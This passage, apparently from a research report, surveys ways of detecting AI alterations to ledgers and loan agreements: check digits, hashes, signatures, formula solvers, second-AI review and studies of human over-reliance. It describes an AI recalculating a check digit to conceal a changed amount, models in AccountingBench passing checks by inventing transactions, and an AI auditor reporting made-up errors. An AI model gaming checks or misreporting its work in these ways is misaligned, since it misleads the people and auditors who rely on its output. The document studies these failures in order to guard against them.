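The next multiple of 11 is 77, so the check digit is 5 and the full number is 48200-5. If someone swaps the 8 and the 2, the weighted sum falls to 66. Adding the 5 gives 71, which isn't a multiple of 11, so the program rejects the number. With these weights, the method catches any error in one digit and any swap of two different digits.

But anyone who knows the weights can calculate a new check digit. For $42,800 it is 0, because the weighted sum, 66, is already a multiple of 11, so an AI that wrote 42800-0 would pass the test. Check digits protect against slips, but not against an integrity attack or an AI that recalculates the check digit along with the amount.

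Control totals check a whole batch of records. Before handing over some invoices, a clerk counts them and adds up their amounts to get the batch total. The clerk can also add up numbers whose sum has no meaning, such as supplier numbers, to get a hash total. Suppose three invoices come from suppliers 1041, 2210 and 3307, giving a hash total of 6,558. If an AI changes 2210 to 2120 while tidying the list, the batch total stays the same, but the hash total falls to 6,468. A batch total misses two changes that cancel each other out, as does a ledger total noted before an edit.

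### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash would reveal those too. SHA-256, the standard method, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. The same file always gives the same code, but changing 3.0 to 3.5 in a 100-page agreement gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same code.

An editor who changes a file can easily calculate a new hash for it, so the original hash has to be kept where the editor can't replace it. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, includes a published hash of its secret test questions. Nobody can work out the questions from the hash, but if Nusrat ever releases them, anyone can check that they are the original ones. The company could similarly send its auditor a hash of its purchases ledger before an AI edits the file.

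A hash of the whole file is too sensitive for this purpose, however. If the company asks an AI to tidy the supplier names, the hash will change whether or not the AI also alters an amount. The company should seal only what ought to stay the same. A program can take the invoice number and amount from each row, put them in a standard format and calculate a hash for that row. If it does this again after the edit, the steel invoice will be the only row that doesn't match. (If the company has kept an untouched copy of the ledger, comparing the two columns of amounts is simpler and works just as well.)

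A digital signature combines a hash with a secret key that only the signer has. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed since someone with the secret key signed it. An AI without the secret key can edit the file but can't make a valid signature for the new version. A typed name or a picture of a signature doesn't protect the file this way.

Even a valid signature doesn't show that the file was right when someone signed it. If the company and its lender digitally sign the loan agreement after Change C, a check of the signatures will find the agreement intact, even though its limit of 3.5 is false.

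The timing of a seal therefore matters more than its strength. If the supplier signs the steel invoice when issuing it, the company and its auditor can verify their copy later, even if it has been kept in a folder where an AI can edit every file. If the company seals the invoice only after the AI has processed it, the seal preserves any changes the AI made.

### Locked and linked figures

Locks prevent changes that seals can only detect. For the tidying job, the company could give the AI only the column of supplier names, or lock the amounts without giving the AI permission to unlock them. In a contract, a program can replace each figure with a placeholder before the AI receives the text, so that the clause reads "does not exceed [LIMIT-1] times EBITDA". After the AI has reworded the clause, the program puts 3.0 back. The AI can't miscopy a number it never received. It could still drop the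 placeholder or move it to another clause, so the program should check that each placeholder occurs exactly once, and someone should still read the new wording.

A linked figure takes its value from a source cell instead of having its own typed copy. For example, the loan agreement could take its limit from the term sheet, and the financial statements could take their purchases from the ledger. Reviewers then have only one figure to check. But an error in the source cell spreads to every linked figure, which is one way Change B can happen. An AI that returns a whole new spreadsheet may also replace links with typed numbers that look the same, so it helps to have a program list any missing links.

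### FormaFin: turning a loan condition into a formula

A seal is no use for figures that are supposed to change, such as a company's debt and earnings each quarter. A lender has to compare these with the loan agreement every time. Hall and Eiers built FormaFin for this task. In their system, a language model reads a loan condition once and writes it as a formula. The company's condition would be

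Total Debt ≤ 3.0 × EBITDA

A solver, an ordinary program that works out when a formula holds, then applies it to each new set of figures. It determines whether the borrower complies, how far earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more the borrower could owe. With debt of $11 million and EBITDA of $4 million, the company complies. Its earnings could fall by 8.3%, to about $3.67 million, or its debt could rise by $1 million. Many real conditions are harder to write as formulas because the limit changes on set dates or after certain events.

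Hall and Eiers used small open models that a lender can run on its own computers, since loan data is often confidential. They first trained the models on 789 formulas written by a larger model. They then trained them on 828 other clauses, without needing correct formulas for these, by having the solver test each formula the models produced at values around the limit stated in the clause. For a limit of 3.0, a formula had to allow ratios of 2.94 and 3.0 and reject 3.06.

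The benchmark has 143 conditions from real loan agreements whose borrowers did not appear in the training data. Hall and Eiers made up 1,064 sets of figures for these conditions and asked 2,527 questions about them. Their main model, with 7 billion parameters, got 94.8% right, and versions built on two other models got 92.6% and 96.8%. When the same 7-billion-parameter model read the clauses and answered directly, without FormaFin's training or a solver, it got 64.8% right. A model ten times its size got 79.1%.

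Models that answered directly did worst when the borrower was slightly over the limit, which is when a lender most needs the right answer.

| Method | Earnings could fall 20% before a breach | Borrower 1% to 5% over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, answering directly | 76.5% | 44.7% |
| 70-billion-parameter model, answering directly | 94.6% | 52.2% |
| FormaFin | 94.8% | 94.9% |

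The smaller model detected 75.9% of these breaches but calculated the shortfall in earnings correctly in only 4.6% of cases. FormaFin avoids this problem because the solver does the arithmetic. Hall and Eiers used its formulas to check the answers of seven other models and caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors.

A formula can pass every test and still be wrong. Over three training runs, 397 formulas gave the right answer for every set of figures in the benchmark. When the solver compared each one with a reference formula over all possible figures and dates, 50 of them (about one in eight) gave a different answer in at least one case. Of these, 47 applied a condition before the date it took effect, a situation none of the tests covered.

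A lender would have no reference formula, so Hall and Eiers also had the solver compare formulas from two separately trained models. The formulas agreed for 132 of the 143 conditions, and 98.4% of the answers for those conditions were right. For the other 11, only 38.4% were right, so an analyst should read those clauses. Agreement didn't prove a formula correct, because 19 of the 132 agreed formulas differed from the reference in some cases, nearly all of them involving dates.

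The benchmark probably overstates FormaFin's accuracy. The reference formulas came from two AI models, and Hall and Eiers kept only clauses on which the two models' interpretations matched, which favours simple clauses. On the 27 clauses with changing dates or conditions, accuracy fell to 88.8%. The benchmark also supplies Total Debt as a single amount, so it doesn't test whether the software would detect a new definition that leaves out leases.

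A formula also depends on the clause and figures it is given. If an AI makes Change C before FormaFin reads the agreement, the formula will contain 3.5, and the solver will accept debts that breach the true limit. After Change B, the solver will calculate correctly but use earnings that are $5,400 too high.

The solver could look for Change C, though Hall and Eiers don't test this. A lender could have FormaFin write a formula for the clause as it stood before the AI's edit and another for the edited version, then have the solver search for figures that give different results. Here it might return a debt of $13 million and EBITDA of $4 million, which breach the old limit but not the new one. Unlike a redline, this comparison would not flag harmless rewording, provided the model had translated both versions correctly.

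### How many planted errors a second AI finds

A second AI can review a document even if nobody has sealed it or replaced its figures with formulas. Researchers have mostly tested this by planting errors in scientific papers, which repeat the same figures in summaries, text and tables, as company accounts do.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers and had two open models review them. When asked for an ordinary review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. The errors closest to Change A were numbers in the abstract or introduction that no longer matched the results, such as a speed-up of 2.25 times changed to 2.5. In ordinary reviews, Qwen2.5-VL found 1% to 3% of these errors and Pixtral-Large found 20% to 36%.

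Stronger models do much better, especially with detailed instructions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers. The numeric errors included swapped digits and small differences between the abstract and the main text. The table gives the share of numeric errors that models found in the 15 astrophysics papers, first with a one-sentence request for a review and then with long instructions on what to check.

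| Reviewer | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7 with tools for running code) | 42.2% | 91.1% |

Claude Code could run calculations in both cases. It wrote and ran 21 scripts when given the detailed instructions, but with the short request it only read each paper and replied. An accountant who wants an AI to recalculate a ledger should ask for that explicitly and check that it did. Each percentage comes from about 45 errors, so small differences between reviewers may be chance.

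Recall can be higher still when the task is to redo one calculation from known inputs. Nusrat gave 12 models the inputs and a colleague's result, and asked whether the result was right. The five best models each caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct results. However, the errors were mostly large, with 85% changing the result by 5% or more.

An error is harder for a reviewer to find when it contradicts nothing else in the document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important information. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. An AI that reads only the loan agreement after Change C has the same difficulty, because nothing else in the document conflicts with 3.5.

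In long legal and financial documents, whether a check catches an error also depends on how the software divides the work. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, planted contradictions between distant sections. In a licence agreement, for example, one section capped a liability and another removed the cap for data breaches. In a test on a fund prospectus and a software specification, a single AI that read the whole document found 87.5% of the contradictions. When the software split each document among five AI workers and merged their reports, it found 15.0%. Some commercial products divide documents like this without telling the user. If an AI changed the debt limit in the main clause but not in the borrower's reporting form, such a product could easily miss the mismatch.

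Wrong legal citations are hard to detect, even for strong models. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could find citations that someone had replaced with wrong ones. They found nearly all the easy replacements, but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hard ones in court opinions and 51.5% to 82.7% in lawyers' briefs.

An AI may also report errors that don't exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro look for planted errors such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". It found 18 of 30 in one set of ten papers, but only 4 of 144 in a set of 48. In the larger set it reported invented phrases such as "telepathic squirrel", with page numbers. The model had to fetch the papers from the web and may not have opened many of them. A program can filter out invented phrases by searching the document for each phrase the AI reports.

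### Whether a different model helps

An AI that checks its own edits may make the same mistake twice. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for other differences.

Nusrat found a clear case of this in calculations for radiation treatment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a necessary correction in all 20 of its own calculations. When checking results, it accepted all 20 that lacked the correction and wrongly flagged 19 of the 20 that included it. But some models also miss mistakes they usually avoid in their own work. GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, yet accepted 16 of 20 worksheets that left it out.

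Checking with the same model can still help. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim and look up its source or recalculate it, which the model may not have done while writing. If an AI miscopied an entry from the steel invoice by accident, the same model would probably notice when asked to compare that entry with the invoice.

Even so, a different model is often the better choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking improved answers most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed code and documents with 150 planted errors, all probably written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found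 56.7%. However, this wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why changing the model family may help only a little. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false statements that two models each accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

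*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 1% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, which would raise that overlap to 4.2% and 3.3%. If both models came from the same family but each accepted 5% of false statements, the overlap would be 2.0%. In this example, halving each model's error rate therefore helps more than using models from different families. The correlations come from open models judging simple statements, and could be higher or lower for models reviewing a ledger.

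Adding more models soon stops helping for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Because they tended to be wrong about the same sentences, their nine votes were worth only about two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy.

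As with human reviewers, giving one checker the term sheet would help more than adding a second checker without it. A planted instruction could also mislead both the writer and the checker if they read the same document.

### The cost of false alarms

The table applies some of these rates to 10,000 items, 100 of which are wrong. For the seal, the items are ledger amounts, and the wrong ones are those an AI changed after the company sealed them. For the formulas, the items are a model's answers about loan limits, and for the second AI, they are medical physics results. Because the items differ, the rows give only a rough idea of the workload from each kind of check.

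| Check | Wrong items found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A hash for each row, made before the edit | 100 | 0 |
| FormaFin, checking Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96 | 564 |
| FormaFin, where two formulas agree | 94 to 100 | 79 at most |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as second AI | 99 | 396 |
| GPT-6 Luna as second AI | 95 | 1,188 |

The seal raises no false alarms as long as the program puts the amounts in the same format both times, but it can't find an amount that was already wrong when the company sealed it. FormaFin's false alarms mostly come from wrongly written formulas, so an analyst who corrects one formula removes the alarms it would have caused every quarter. False alarms are far less common where two formulas agree, but about 11% of the questions don't have two agreeing formulas and go to an analyst.

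A second AI can raise new false alarms with every document. In FinVerBench, most models flagged nearly every unaltered set of statements. In one test in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), an AI reported 221 possible contradictions in a long set of rules, and only three were real. Zubeldia and colleagues got much better results. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on unaltered papers were clearly false. But their own system still raised 106 flags on 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Most were real or arguable problems, but an accountant with a similar list would have to read all of it to find the flag about an altered amount.

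False alarms do more damage if the AI can also make corrections. In Nusrat's test, GPT-6 Luna wrongly flagged 18 correct results, and all 18 corrections it proposed were wrong. A second AI should therefore report a suspicious figure and leave it unchanged until someone has checked the source.

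## How relying on AI drafts weakens the checks

When software flags a figure in an AI's draft, a person still has to open the source and decide which is right. That person may be less careful because an AI wrote the draft. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. People check a draft less when drafts of that kind are usually right.
2. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.
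3. When the same AI prepares the figures, the reconciliation and the explanation, their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.
4. People who stop doing a task lose some of the skill they need to review it.

If all four are true, a company that adopts a good AI will have fewer errors in its drafts, but its reviewers will find a smaller share of them. The total number of errors that get through may still fall. Suppose the AI reduces the share of faulty drafts from 10% to 1%, while the share of those that reviewers catch falls from 90% to 40%. Then 0.6% of the final documents are wrong instead of 1%.

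That improvement applies only to accidental errors. Someone who plants an instruction in an invoice can cause an error no matter how accurate the AI normally is, and the chance that a reviewer catches the error has fallen from 90% to 40%.

### People check less when drafts are usually right

This over-reliance, or automation bias, leads to two kinds of mistake. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). An accountant makes the first kind of mistake by accepting a false $5,400 discount that an AI proposes, and the second by overlooking the altered steel invoice because the AI's summary mentions no discrepancies.

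The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Effort matters in accounting too, though most participants were probably not accountants. A reviewer can accept a figure such as $42,800 immediately but has to find the invoice to correct it.

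Experiments in finance have found that people's opinion of a tool affects their judgement. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* reports that the impression that their data tools were sophisticated biased auditors. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been missing signs of misstatements. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, finance managers responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Among managers whose companies used AI, those who saw evidence from an AI system accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's than those who saw evidence from a person. Neither experiment tested whether people overlook an altered figure.

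*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a small controlled study of 36 people who supervised an AI writing code. They felt confident even as they missed faults that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. An accountant who adds up the ledger after Change B and feels reassured when the total agrees is doing much the same.

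Checking less can also be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking a draft. Let *q* be the chance that the draft contains an error, κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one, *R* the minutes needed to fix it, and *c* the minutes it costs if nobody finds it. After *V* minutes of checking, the chance of still having missed the error is *e*^(−*V*/κ). A sensible reviewer goes on until another minute of checking saves no more than a minute later, which happens when

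*q* × *e*^(−*V*/κ) = κ / (*c* − *R*)

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error. The right side doesn't contain *q*, so a more accurate AI saves the reviewer time without making the final documents any better. Greater accuracy improves the documents only once *q* falls below the value on the right. Checking is then no longer worth the effort, and the reviewer should stop.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to fix, and an error that nobody finds wastes 600 minutes. The right side is then 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

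| Drafts with an error | Checking time | Errors found | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

So recall can fall from 92% to 15% even if the reviewer is unbiased. However, if a wrong debt limit would lead to 600 hours of lost time instead of 600 minutes, a lawyer should keep checking drafts unless the AI gets fewer than about one in 7,200 wrong.

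The reviewer also has to know how often the AI is wrong. If 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do, the reviewer checks for 0.8 minutes and 8.5% of the drafts go out with an error, ten times as many as before. Lijo tested this kind of mistake on an AI reviewer, which compared briefs containing nine figures each with company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. This result matters for companies that use a second AI as a checker, though it isn't evidence about people.

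### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Most of the evidence here comes from experiments in which people search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the best-known result, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It separately estimated how well people could tell a target from a harmless item and how much evidence they wanted before reporting one. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no clear change in their ability. The paper found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists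 and security officers. If the same is true of accountants, experience won't protect them from this effect.

The effect may well be smaller in an accounts office. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. The shift was also larger when the experimenters told people after each picture whether they had been right. That feedback teaches people how rare targets are. Accountants seldom get it, and the effect disappeared in some realistic tasks without it, such as spotting road hazards.

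The effect of rarity also depends on the task. A weapon looks different from a hairdryer, but $42,800 looks like any other amount until someone compares it with the invoice. In the closest experiment that Caruso and colleagues mention, people judged whether two photographs of strangers showed the same face, and rarity led to more misses only when they got feedback. The premise therefore seems better supported for an accountant who reads down a ledger looking for anything odd than for one who compares each entry with its invoice. Most of the experiments also had targets in 2% to 5% of pictures, whereas Change A alters one entry in 10,000.

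Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce missed errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in one condition where only 10% of the items were targets. Individuals in that condition missed more than half of the targets, so the majority was usually wrong about them. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote misses about 65%. If one reviewer's doubt is enough to make someone open the invoice, the three miss only 22%. A four-eyes rule should therefore never let one reviewer's approval override another's doubt.

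### The same AI prepares everything

Suppose the company's AI makes Change B while tidying the ledger. At the end of the month, the company asks it to reconcile the ledger and explain why purchases were lower than expected. The AI takes the supplier's balance from the ledger it has already edited, finds no difference, and writes that the company bought slightly less steel. The reviewer now has a reconciliation and an explanation that agree with the ledger, but both are based on that same edited ledger.

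Agreement between two figures is evidence that they are right only if an error would probably have made them disagree. Suppose the ledger total has a 1% chance of being wrong, and reconciling it with the suppliers' own statements would reveal 90% of wrong totals. If that reconciliation finds no difference, the chance of a wrong total falls to about 0.1%. If both sides of the reconciliation come from the edited ledger, they will match whether or not the total is right, and the chance stays at 1%.

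The best experimental support is AccountingBench, in which models passed monthly checks by inventing transactions. It shows how an AI can produce a false reconciliation, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers accept one. A fraud that predates AI drafting shows what can happen when nobody independent reconciles the records. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, recount how John Rusnak, a trader at the bank Allfirst, hid losses of $691 million for four years by manipulating spreadsheet data and persuading a supervisor that nobody needed to reconcile the paperwork. The fraud came to light when someone noticed that the reconciliations had stopped.

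One objection is that the source of the records matters, not who compares them. An AI that gets a statement directly from the bank and can't edit it has an independent source, even if it also prepared the ledger. Small companies have also long had a single bookkeeper who does everything. This is a good objection, and it suggests that reviewers should find out where each side of a reconciliation came from before checking whether the two sides agree.

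Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar rule for valuations. An AI shouldn't both set the range of acceptable values and certify that its own value falls within it. If it does both, the company should split the task or have a person lead it. They haven't tested whether the rule improves accountants' judgement.

### People lose the skill to review

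The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Rogelberg (2025) reports on a study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and then found fewer abnormalities when they worked without it. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

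The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and paid less attention without it. An accountant reviewing AI drafts could fall into the same habit, but checking an amount against an invoice takes less trained perception than spotting a growth in a moving image. For the accountant, the greater danger is probably forgetting which record to check.

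Thorne and Collins describe a loss of that kind at the Hobart Cup, an Australian horse race. The organisers used a spreadsheet that gave the wrong position for the starting barrier. Experienced staff knew about the error and corrected it each time. After they left, nobody made the correction, and the 2026 race was about 37 metres shorter than advertised. AI was not involved, but a company whose AI has taken over its bookkeeping could lose such knowledge in the same way.

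There is less evidence from accounting itself. As described under four-eyes review, junior auditors who had prepared basic audit work found more mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed it. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automation makes auditors less motivated and so worsens their judgement, and they propose two experiments to test this. A qualitative study by Seethamraju and Hecimovic found that audit firms were prepared for the risk, by controlling their use of AI and giving junior staff extra training, although firms have an obvious reason to describe themselves as prepared.

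A randomised study of about 100 law students suggests that using AI for one stage of a task need not weaken the next. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, some of the students used AI to summarise legal materials, which improved that work by 50% to 70%. All the students then wrote a legal analysis without AI. Those who had used it earlier did better, probably because they understood the materials better when they began writing. The study can't show what happens after people leave the work to AI for months.

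In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse. So a lawyer who has written a good clause has reason to compare it carefully with the AI's revision.

### What the surveys count

Two software companies published surveys in 2026 on errors that got past the checks. The first, Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, covers 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 top executives. Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed, but 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company. FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny* adds that the confidence question was about AI output in annual reports, and that fewer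 practitioners (76%) were confident.

The second survey is from Macabacus, which sells software to finance firms. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of these, 46% chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The headline of the company's press release, *62% of financial services professionals* (Macabacus, 2026), overstates the result because it mentions only clients and presents a belief as fact.

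Both companies sell products that are supposed to reduce such errors, so they benefit from alarming figures. The larger problem is that respondents can't report errors they haven't noticed. Workiva's 26% counts only companies whose audits found an error, so a company that never audits its AI's work adds nothing to it, however many errors it makes. If half of the companies with errors found one, the true share is 52%, and if only a third did, it is 78%. Macabacus' figure includes unnoticed errors, but only as guesses. Neither survey can show how often an AI alters a figure.

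In the Macabacus survey, 43% of analysts and associates said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. Junior staff often produce the drafts, so their confidence may let errors reach the senior reviewer unchecked. Still, 85% of respondents spent at least half an hour checking AI-generated work before it went to a client.

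Records of public failures have the same limitation as surveys. Thorne and Collins classified 121 spreadsheet failures that became public between 1995 and 2026. Formula mistakes, typing errors and errors in moving data caused 71 of them. Thorne and Collins don't attribute any of the failures to AI, but they would probably have classified an altered figure as a typing error if it looked like one.

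Their claims about AI as an author are forecasts based on other research. They expect AI to make fewer small slips but to repeat its mistakes, so that one wrong formula is wrong everywhere it appears. They also expect it to produce spreadsheets faster than people can understand them. An auditor's sample would probably include some of the repeated errors, but a reviewer who doesn't understand the formulas may not recognise them as errors.

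### The Deloitte Australia refund

In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a report containing errors made by AI that the firm's own review had missed. The Australian government had paid the firm about A$440,000 to examine the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the 237-page report in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. One was a book on a subject outside the field of its supposed author, a law professor at the same university. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

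The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte had confirmed some footnotes and references in the report were wrong and would repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a generative AI system. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

Anyone could have discovered that the book reference was false by searching for the title, yet neither the firm nor the department did so before publication. Rudge found the false references because he knew the field well enough to be suspicious. The case shows that a large firm's review can miss errors that are easy to check. It doesn't show that using AI made the reviewers less careful, since they might also have missed false references from a human author.

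### Evidence that AI helps, and that auditors distrust it

Some studies find that people work better with AI. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 law students on a task similar to checking a ledger against invoices. A company that has bought someone's unpaid debt asks a court for a judgment, and the reviewer must check the amount, dates and addresses against the case file. Half of the reviews came from students who had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and quoted the evidence for it. These students were right 5.6% more often and worked 25.9% faster.

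Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The table gives recall for the six requirements that some cases failed.

| Requirement | Cases with a defect | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| Request matches complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Chain of ownership | 9 | 5 | 5 |
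| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 105 | 81 | 87 |

Overall recall rose from 77% to 83%. For the balance of the debt, the item closest to an altered invoice amount, students with AI found one fewer defect. That difference is too small to mean anything, but the result does show that overall recall can rise without people finding more false amounts.

The study is evidence against the idea that AI always makes reviewers worse. It is weaker evidence about the situation the four premises describe, because up to 16% of cases failed a given requirement and the students used the assistant for only a few hours. Worledge and colleagues warn that people might come to rely on it too much over weeks or months. They also found that human review without AI missed many errors. Of 100 cases that a California court had approved, 37 contained errors that the company should have had to correct first,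 and another four should have failed outright.

A 2025 field study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, using data from 79 small and mid-sized firms, linked generative AI in bookkeeping to monthly accounts that were ready 7.5 days sooner and ledgers with 12% more detail. More detail should make an invoice easier to trace, but neither measure shows whether the amounts were right. The firms also chose whether to use AI, so other differences between them may explain the results.

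Auditors can also trust AI too little. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) published researchers' account of experiments in which auditors received advice from a specialist. The advice always reached the same conclusion, but how much the specialist relied on AI varied. Auditors who had first thought about their weakest skills were more likely to discount good advice that relied heavily on AI, while those who had thought about their strongest skills were not. Gies Business (2026) also describes the experiments and presents the distrust as a way of coping with a threat to one's skills.

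In research commissioned by the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS, 2026), 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could produce errors or wrong decisions. Huang and colleagues conclude from earlier audit experiments that auditors should neither accept nor resist AI across the board. Distrust does little to help find a single altered figure unless it leads the auditor to open the right invoice. An auditor who distrusts the whole ledger equally will waste time on the 9,999 correct entries.

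### Planted errors

A company can make errors less rare by planting some. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a rare target letter among similar letters. In some blocks, they added displays that always contained a target and afterwards showed the students where it was. In an experiment with 32 students, this raised detection of targets in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. Airports already do something similar by adding pictures of weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

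The benefit applied only to the kind of target that the experimenters had planted. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students became better at finding Ts but not Os. A company that plants swapped digits in its ledger therefore shouldn't expect its lawyers or accountants to become better at noticing a changed debt limit.

Other studies are less favourable. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases among breast scans improved detection no more than having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these bursts also increased false alarms.

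Planted errors can also be used to measure recall, even if they don't make people more alert. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of recall for errors of that kind is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. That is imprecise, but most firms have no estimate. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before anybody pays an invoice or signs a contract.

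### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can also write down an answer before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions in general. Huang and colleagues include this step in a procedure for accountants, who record their own estimate, see the AI's answer with links to its sources, check the evidence, and then write down their conclusion and reasons.

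Having the accountant make an estimate first has drawbacks. The estimate may be wrong, and the accountant may then find it hard to give up. The extra step also takes time, and people may come to treat it as a formality. These drawbacks are minor for a single debt limit but, as with retyping invoices, too great for all 10,000 ledger entries.

### Required tracing to source

A rule that reviewers must trace figures to their sources works best if the sources are easy to open. The assistant in the study by Worledge and colleagues picked out quotations and tables from the case file. A program then searched for each one in the original documents and discarded any it couldn't find. The students saw only evidence that was in the file, and could open the page it came from. This design may explain much of the students' improvement, although the study didn't test an assistant without it.

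Even with a link to the right page, a reviewer checking a figure still has to find the correct cell and read the number. The link may also lead to the wrong page. Huang and colleagues searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the origins of 18 figures. Two search methods each ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. With either method, a reviewer who opened only the first result would have seen the wrong page for the other five.

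Tracing a draft's contents also can't reveal what is missing from it, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out about legal drafts written by AI. To find a deleted invoice, reviewers need to start from suppliers' statements, as auditors do.

### Rotating manual work

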